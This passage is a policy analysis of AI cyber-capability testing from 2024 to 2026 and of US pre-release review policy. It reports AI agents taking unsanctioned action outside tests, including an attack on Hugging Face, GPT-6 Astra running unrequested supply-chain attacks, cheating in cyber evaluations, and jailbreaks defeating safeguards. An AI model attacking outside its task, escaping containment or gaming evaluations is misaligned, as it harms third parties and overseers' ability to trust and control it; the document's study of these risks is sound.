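This lets a university virologist keep getting useful help while a new anonymous account gets less. But developers have little evidence about how much such restrictions reduce the risk. Hanke and colleagues proposed measuring this in uplift studies by giving some participants a version with safeguards and others a version without. Active Site switched the classifiers off for everyone in its AI group, so its trial couldn't measure their effect.

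## Tests of cyber capability, 2024 to 2026

Evaluators can test a model's ability to attack computers more directly than its ability to help someone make a biological virus. They can set up a server with a real security flaw, let the model attack it, and delete the server afterwards. The test doesn't require a laboratory, and software can usually check whether the attack worked.

Published test results show fast progress. In late 2024, the best models solved less than half of a set of competition puzzles. In April 2026, a model took over a simulated company network without human help. Also in 2026, some models attacked organisations that were not part of the test they were undergoing.

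### Attackers, scale and existing tools

Appendix E of the January 2025 misuse draft applies the draft's general method to cyber attacks. Like the rest of the draft, it is voluntary and unfinished. There are too many attackers to profile individually, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests grouping them by motive and sophistication, as defenders already do. Criminals mostly want money, while states want secrets or sabotage. Some groups can afford "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and others rely on publicly available tools. The appendix also mentions political activists, lone individuals, and groups that sell access to networks.

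A model could increase the harm these attackers do in three ways:

- automation, which lets the same attackers carry out more attacks;
- attainment, which makes each attack more likely to succeed;
- accessibility, which lets more people attempt an attack.

The choice of test depends on which threat the evaluator is worried about. A model might write scam emails no better than a skilled criminal's but a thousand times as fast, and an evaluator who compared only the quality of the emails would miss the danger posed by that speed.

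Attackers already automate much of their work with ordinary software, so the center uses those tools as the baseline. It suggests identifying the steps that slow a particular group of attackers down and checking whether the model removes any of them. Some targets are safe today only because they aren't worth an expert's time, and cheap automation could make them worth attacking.

The center also shows how to turn a capability into a rough estimate of harm. If a model can instantly do a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many attacks. If nothing else changes, harm from that kind of attack rises by 25%. The true figure could be lower if the extra targets are harder to break into, or higher if faster attacks attract more attackers. For rare disasters, the center suggests multiplying the damage by the *increase* in likelihood that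 the model causes.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on the figure for existing harm, and the center acknowledges that good data may not exist. Their main use is probably to make the evaluator name the step that the model speeds up, because a developer that can't name one has little basis for choosing a test.

How reliable a model must be also depends on the attack. An attacker with a private copy of a program can keep retrying an exploit (a way of using a flaw), but against a closely monitored network the first failure may expose the attacker. The center therefore recommends deciding how accurate the model would have to be, and which defences it would meet, before designing the evaluation.

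### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

Most cyber benchmarks use capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from competitions for human hackers. Competitors break into a small program or website to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Grading is automatic, and competition records show how long people took.

Puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software, and they are designed to be solvable and entertaining. Being given a puzzle also reveals that a flaw exists, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on software that has no usable flaw. The center warns against reading a puzzle score as a measure of real-world ability. It accepts puzzles for comparing models, because a model that does worse on them than models already on the market is unlikely to be much better at real attacks.

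Other tests use real software with known flaws or flaws that the evaluators planted. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a test may cover only one. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far the model gets towards running its own code on the target, so a high score doesn't show that the model could have found the flaws.

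In tests of whether a model can find software flaws, graders who compare its answers with a list of known flaws may mark a real, previously unknown flaw as a mistake. The choice of software also matters, because skill at finding memory errors is weak evidence of skill at finding design faults in a login system.

A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can link many steps together. The model has to explore the network, gain access to one machine after another and keep track of what it has learned. A model that is good at the individual skills may still fail to combine them. Ranges are expensive to build, so evaluators have few of them, and a result may depend on the peculiarities of one network. The model usually starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover how an attacker would get in.

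None of these forms works well for social engineering, in which attackers trick people into letting them in. The center calls automated tests of this less mature because they have to account for human reactions.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The center, then called US AISI, worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

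The American evaluators used Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt and access to standard security software. The evaluators counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, which suits attacks that are easy to retry.

The British half of the test had 47 puzzles, 32 of them private. Specialists rated each puzzle by the skill it required. The levels ran from a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with no security training, through an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience, up to a well-resourced state. Most of the puzzles were at the two lowest levels and none was above the level of an individual expert, so the test could not have detected state-level ability.

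US AISI and UK AISI, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), and in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), summarised the results. The table adds the non-expert scores from their technical reports:

| Puzzles solved within ten attempts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 40 public puzzles | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
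| UK, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

The o1 technical report's opening summary lists the model's apprentice-level score as 46%, but its detailed results and NIST's web page both list 36%.

Small differences in the table mean little. The upgraded Sonnet scored 32.5% on the American puzzles and 35% a month later, when it was a comparison model in the o1 test, a difference of one puzzle. The clearest difference was o1's lead on Cybench, where it solved every puzzle that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

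In both tests, no model solved any of the 16 puzzles that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI also checked how much human help Claude 3.5 Sonnet would need on three of the harder puzzles, which showed where it got stuck in a way that a score of zero alone would not. In the first, the model found two of three flaws but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In the second, it worked out a correct plan but failed to carry it out. In the third, specialists gave it the right strategy and part of the code, and it still did not produce a working exploit. On these tasks, the model would have been of limited use to an attacker who lacked the skill to finish the job.

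The Sonnet exercise included a separate test of the model's built-in safeguards. US AISI got past them in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its training to refuse. So in 2024 the model's limited ability did more than its refusals to prevent serious misuse.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) stated that the Sonnet results did not indicate whether the model was safe to release. They had tried only one basic design for the software around the model, and had spent much less than a person would be paid for the same work. Both choices could have made the scores too low. For o1, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also reviewed the transcripts and gave their opinions on how realistic the puzzles were. These opinions were useful because a puzzle score does not show whether real attackers need the skill.

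UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put AI models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50% in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

### The center's evaluations of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the center, then called CAISI, published its first large public evaluation since its change of name. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

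CAISI later listed cyber scores in an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit publicly catalogued flaws, and Cybench is the puzzle set from 2024.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
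| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4 scored almost equally on the benchmark of catalogued flaws, but GPT-5 scored far higher on the puzzle benchmark. The open model gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on puzzles and much lower on catalogued flaws, so a ranking based on either benchmark alone would have been misleading. DeepSeek V3.1 scored much closer to gpt-oss than to the best American model.

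Commerce presented the results mainly as a matter of national competition, and Lutnick called DeepSeek's weakness a reason not to rely on foreign AI. A low cyber score is a fault for a buyer who wants help with security work, but it is reassuring for someone worried about misuse. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the evaluators used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American comparison models, which is a more worrying result for misuse. That figure matters less for an open model, though, because users can remove its refusals.

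The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was more systematic. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the selection in advance, so nobody could choose benchmarks that made DeepSeek look bad. For cyber it built a set of 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University:

| Model | Cyber puzzles solved | Overall score, all five fields |
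|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 71% | 1260 |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 46% | 999 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (estimated) | 800 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 749 |

The overall score comes from a statistical model like the one in NIST AI 800-3. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are roughly 13 times as high. If V4 Pro had a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a little over a 75% chance.

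The center concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed much like GPT-5. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched others that were only two months old. The center used some unpublished tests, which may explain some of the difference.

The eight-month figure is not a reliable measure of cyber ability. Cyber was one of five fields, and the center ran V4 Pro on only part of the puzzle set, then used the statistical model to estimate the rest. That estimate assumes the same puzzles are hard for V4 Pro as for other models, so it could be wrong if V4 Pro has unusual strengths. UK AISI, which tested cyber ability alone, found in July that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

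This gap is roughly how long defenders have after an ability first appears in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download. In Appendix E, the center suggests giving verified defenders early access to a capable model so that they can find and fix flaws first. It also warns that many organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them. Four months would be very little time for such organisations.

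### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines, because even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

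In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the range in six of ten attempts. This version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's report as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show that the rise from three to six on the first range was a real improvement, but the Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence because no earlier model had completed that range.

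In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers and never reached any industrial equipment, so UK AISI rightly declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

By July, completing The Last Ones was no longer rare. The center and UK AISI used the range in a joint test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for download. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the later results in this table:

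| Model | Results published | Complete attacks | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's average was barely above Opus 4.6's, yet it finished once, so evaluators need both figures.

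The gap was wider on ExploitBench. The most capable American models ran their own code on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. Kimi K3's overall score of 32% came entirely from partial progress toward exploiting the flaws.

These results also depend on the computing budget. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. The center allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro and its competitors 1 million weighted tokens per cyber puzzle. The tasks differ, so the budgets need not match, but each score measures what a model did within its budget, and a state could spend far more.

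### Missing defenders and disabled safeguards

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route to the end. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

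An invented example shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose a model completes the range in 60% of attempts, and a real company of the same design has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The attack would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95³²), reducing the success rate to about 12%. But an attacker who independently targeted 20 such companies would still have about a 92% chance of taking over at least one.

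The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to set off an alarm, but a model that knew about the alarms might behave more carefully. UK AISI found in 2024 that o1-preview could warn a user when a technique might set off an alert. So nobody can correct a score from an undefended range by reducing it by a standard amount. UK AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and active responses, partly because undefended ones no longer separate the best models. The Decoder, in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, described UK AISI's existing tests as saturated.

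For the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models. Those models' results therefore apply to attackers who bypass the safeguards or steal the model, and to customers whom the developer trusts with a less restricted version. They overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Once its parameters were public, anyone with enough computing power could run the same model that the evaluators tested. The American models were far more capable, but Kimi K3 may have been more useful to a criminal who could not get around their safeguards. The published comparison shows which models are more capable, but a developer or government concerned with misuse also has to consider availability.

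### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of the decision, came seven months after the company first treated a model as High, the level below. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

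OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This resembles the staged release in Appendix E, although OpenAI acted under its own framework rather than the center's draft.

OpenAI's "Critical" rating is the company's judgement about its own model, and no government document sets a public level of cyber ability to compare it with. The center's draft has no pass marks, and the threshold in the 2026 executive order is classified. The rating therefore can't be translated into a number of steps on the UK range or a share of puzzles solved. It does show that OpenAI considered the risk serious enough to restrict its own product, at a commercial cost.

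On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked to, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services supplied by a third party.) The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that a pre-release version with its cyber filters off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

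Most tests in this field measure whether a model can attack a target when told to. Here the evaluators measured how often the model attacked something outside its instructions. A highly capable model could do this less often than a moderately capable one, so neither result can substitute for the other. The filters were off, and the rate for the public version may be lower. But evaluators routinely switch filters off, so the rate without filters is the relevant one for planning their tests.

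### Isolation, monitoring and notification

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cited the attack as a sign that results from undefended cyber ranges deserve attention. UK AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

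The testers were a leading developer and a government institute with years of experience, so carelessness by inexperienced testers does not fully explain what happened. The center's draft does not cover accidents and offers them little help. Appendix E refers to testing in "isolated, simulated, or otherwise non-harmful contexts" but gives no instructions for making sure that a test is isolated.

A standard should specify which outside connections a test may have and who checks, before the first run, that all others are closed. The check must be stricter for more capable models, because a model that is good at breaking into systems may also be good at getting out of one. In March 2026, UK AISI published a benchmark that tests whether agents can escape the closed environments evaluators put them in. Evaluators could run a similar test first and strengthen the barriers if the model escapes.

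Isolation makes some tests less realistic. Attackers use the internet, so a model tested offline may do worse than it would if an attacker were using it. Evaluators can supply local copies of the tools and documents the model is likely to need. If a test needs a live connection, the evaluator should have to justify it in writing and accept closer supervision.

Evaluators need to monitor tests as they run. They often read transcripts afterwards to check a score, but that is too late to protect anyone outside the test. A standard could require automatic alerts when an agent tries to reach something out of bounds, and a named person with the authority to stop the test. This would also improve the measurements, because a model that breaks the rules to get an answer has not shown the skill being tested. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

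The Hugging Face incident shows why notification needs its own rules. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI, which was running the test, did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face therefore could not have learned the source from OpenAI for a week after the attack ended. An evaluator should know in advance whom to contact at an affected organisation, at the model's developer and in government, and how many hours it has to do so. It should contact the affected organisation even before it is certain of the cause, since the victim may need to shut down machines while the evaluator is still reading its logs.

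## Pre-release agreements and a classified cyber benchmark, May to November 2026

The center can test a closed model before release only if the developer provides access. In 2024, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include all the leading developers.

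### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI, as the center was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The agreements let the center evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the companies. Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

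Specialists from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS, the interagency task force that the center runs. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. This could make cyber tests more realistic, because the NSA presumably knows things about foreign hackers that it can't put in a public benchmark. However, a developer's engineers may lack the clearance to see exactly what their own model did.

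The center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Others may have taken place after release. The center did not break the total down by company or type of risk, and its published reports cover far fewer models. In its announcement, the center also did not specify a minimum testing period or say whether a company could object to the publication of its results.

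By 11 May, the link to the announcement led to an error message and later to the center's home page, according to *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*, a Reuters report carried by Republic World. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told the center to take the page down while they finished an executive order. Nothing suggests that the agreements lapsed.

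### How Claude Mythos changed the policy

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which took over the simulated company network in UK tests, also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defences.

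The government was largely unprepared, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more funding for the center. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks after the release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and hospitals, still did not have access to the model.

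So officials needed to learn about a dangerous cyber capability before it was widely available, and to get the model to defenders early. The order that followed addresses both needs, though it does not mention Mythos.

According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

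### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The testing provisions, in section 3, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a benchmark and a framework for voluntary access. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department) acting through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security acting through CISA's director.

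Under section 3(a), they had to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and Department of War officials.

It is unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The words "such a determination" directly follow the threshold, but under section 3(b), developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model under development qualifies. In practice, the NSA will probably have the most influence over both decisions, since it runs the process that produces the scores.

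Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework. A developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

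The order's window is the 30 days before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, though several press accounts described it as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to some banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September. A window tied to public release would begin on 1 November. The earlier date gives officials more time to act on what they find. The order sets no window for a developer that releases a model to the public without giving it to partners first.

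Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still take part. The order doesn't require the developer to fix what the testers find or wait for the results, or require anyone to publish them. Designation has one other use, in section 2, which directs CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals get access to covered models where appropriate.

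Section 3(c) states that the section cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which a developer deciding whether to volunteer would know. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary as an open question.

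Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also criticised the choice of partners, warning that the government could use that choice against companies it is in conflict with. Shortly before Mythos appeared, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic sued. Still, the government has a sensible reason to take part in the choice, because it may know better than a developer which water company or bank most needs early access.

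### Commerce's smaller role

In 2023, Biden put Commerce in charge of testing guidance. Section 3 of the 2026 order requires the three lead departments to consult Commerce, acting through NIST's director, among others. Tom's Hardware named NIST as one of the agencies building the benchmark, but the order does not give NIST that job. Commerce is also not in the smaller group of officials whom the NSA's director consults on the threshold.

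| | The center's agreements | The framework in section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | The center, within Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Risks tested | National security risks in general | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Models | Those that a company provides | Those above the NSA's threshold |
| Access | Before and after release, for an unstated period | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
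| Setting | Can be classified | Classified benchmark |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Commerce can object when it is consulted, but it cannot block a decision. Its influence may be greater in practice, because the center already had agreements with the main developers and staff who had run dozens of evaluations. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. A Reuters report in October described the center as having a role in the framework.

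It makes sense for the NSA to lead because it has long experience of attacking and defending computer networks, and it can compare a model's work with real attacks that the public never hears about. But it is not a standards body like NIST, which normally publishes drafts, takes comments and explains its methods so that others can use them. A company can use the center's draft on benchmarks to improve its own tests, but it learns nothing from a classified process unless the government shares it.

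### No biological equivalent

Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, and the order never mentions biological or chemical weapons. A model that is excellent at troubleshooting virus experiments but mediocre at hacking would therefore not be a covered frontier model. The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use model would have included such a model if it could substantially help non-experts make a biological or chemical weapon.

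The focus on cyber makes sense because Mythos prompted the order. Cyber tests also suit a short review, because software can run and grade many attempts in a few days. Active Site's laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks, not counting preparation and analysis, so a similar trial could not fit into a 30-day review. A biological review that short would have to rely on question sets, expert assessment and comparisons with models that researchers had already studied in a laboratory.

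The center can still test biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. FedScoop describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from the center's partnership with Scale AI, as a way to help agencies judge the risk from AI models. But no federal document, public or secret, sets a biological threshold like the NSA's cyber threshold, and developers have no official biological designation to ask about.

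The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would fill this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and reviews would cover cyber threats and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release it anyway.

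The bill would give Commerce back a leading role by having it write the regulations. The NSA would still do the reviews, but biological weapons are well outside its usual work, so it would need help from the center, the Department of Energy or health agencies. The bill had only gone to committee by mid-November.

### The halt in publication

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times' syndicated copy of that report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together, but did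 not confirm or deny the halt in her quoted statement.

The report describes a dispute over who should control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluations, and the order was a victory for them. Some other officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. OpenAI wanted to preserve the center and had publicly called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. White House advisers such as the investor David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow releases.

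The center kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, and some public work continued. It and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. NIST released the practices for incidents involving AI agents in October and a draft on measuring uplift in November. A later Associated Press report that the center had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The halt seems to have mainly affected its assessments of particular models, which buyers and outside researchers could use to check developers' claims.

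A temporary pause would make some sense if the government was still deciding which cyber results to classify, since the center might have published something officials later wanted to keep secret. This reason became weaker once the framework was finished. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

### The unpublished framework

The White House met its deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (3 August) cites an official who confirmed that the framework was complete but did not describe its contents. The White House planned to brief companies the next day.

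Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying Axios's reporting. But Semafor found that those companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the briefing. The White House refused to publish the criteria for covered models and the method for assessing them. It would share them only with developers and researchers who needed them. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

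Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, calling the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as Berg (2026) reported in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Two weeks later it narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse connected with the new policy;
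- documents that identify the trusted partners;
- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports, based on the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted, that the government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and claimed it could not release even part of one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

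One of the records, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is probably the framework or a very late draft. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal material such as drafts and advice. The last exemption would not fit a finished policy well if officials had already explained that policy to companies. A judge can review the government's claims, so the refusal may not be final.

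### Arguments for and against secrecy

The White House argues that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This is a strong argument for keeping the test tasks secret, because a cyber benchmark may include working attacks. If a task uses a flaw that nobody has fixed, publishing the task would reveal the flaw to criminals. Even a list of the tested techniques would show attackers what the government thinks models can do.

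Publishing a test can also spoil it, because the tasks and their solutions may end up in a later model's training data. If the threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid designation could tune its model to score just below it.

People outside the government can't check a secret test for mistakes, and even a well-made test can misclassify a model by chance. In a hypothetical benchmark of 20 equally hard tasks, a model is covered if it completes at least ten. A model with a true success rate of 45% on each task shouldn't be covered, but it would reach ten about 41% of the time. One with a true rate of 55% should be covered, but it would fall short about 25% of the time. More tasks or repeated runs would make these errors rarer, but outsiders can't tell how common they are without knowing the number of tasks and runs.

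Developers also can't follow rules they haven't seen. Companies want to know early whether a future model will be covered, because that affects their release dates and security plans. Firms that did not attend the August briefing had to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. A large company can ask its contacts in government, but a start-up may not have any. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials could reduce this problem without changing the order.

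Protect Democracy is concerned that the government could influence which models are released and who can use them. If officials favoured one company, for instance by taking the full 30 days with its rival's models, the public would have no records for comparing the two cases.

The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for the framework than for the tasks. Publishing the rules on who may take part, how the government chooses partners and what a developer gets back would not help anyone hack a computer or train a model to pass the benchmark. A White House spokesperson told reporters that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. That may be legally true, but it doesn't show that publishing these rules would cause any harm.

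The government could also publish some facts about the benchmark, such as the number of tasks, the computing budget for each attempt and the rate of grading errors. Independent experts with security clearance could check the rest. Whether to publish the exact threshold is harder to decide, because knowing it would help both honest developers and those trying to avoid designation. Giving each developer a private answer about its own model, as section 3(b) provides, seems a reasonable compromise.

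### Budget, leadership and independence

The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from 8 November, puts the center's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP put the center's resources for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million because it also counted half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees, with nothing left for computing.

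| Annual budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10 million |
| 2026 resources including the loan | About $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal center | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the center's tasks | $84 million |

The larger IFP estimate includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. Running evaluations is expensive partly because staff have to try different software set-ups and read hundreds of pages of a model's work. IFP used the UK institute as one of its guides, which helps explain why its total is close to the institute's budget. The president's request would nearly triple the appropriation, but officials prepared it before Mythos appeared.

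The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, days after a former Anthropic researcher took the job, the White House asked him to resign. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His replacement left after a few months, and by November NIST's head was also serving as the center's acting director.

In October, after the center had become CAISSI, the White House moved to take closer control of it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters item based on reporting by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White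 House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

The Associated Press then reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could politicize the center's decisions, or that its findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

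The president appoints the commerce secretary, so the center was never independent of the president. But NIST has a reputation for technical work that doesn't favour any company or policy, and a separate chain of command helps to protect that reputation. Under the reported arrangement, testers would answer to the officials who run the policy on model releases, one of whom had reportedly told the center to stop publishing. Neither report mentions anyone changing a finding, but so few assessments are public that outsiders would find such a change hard to detect.

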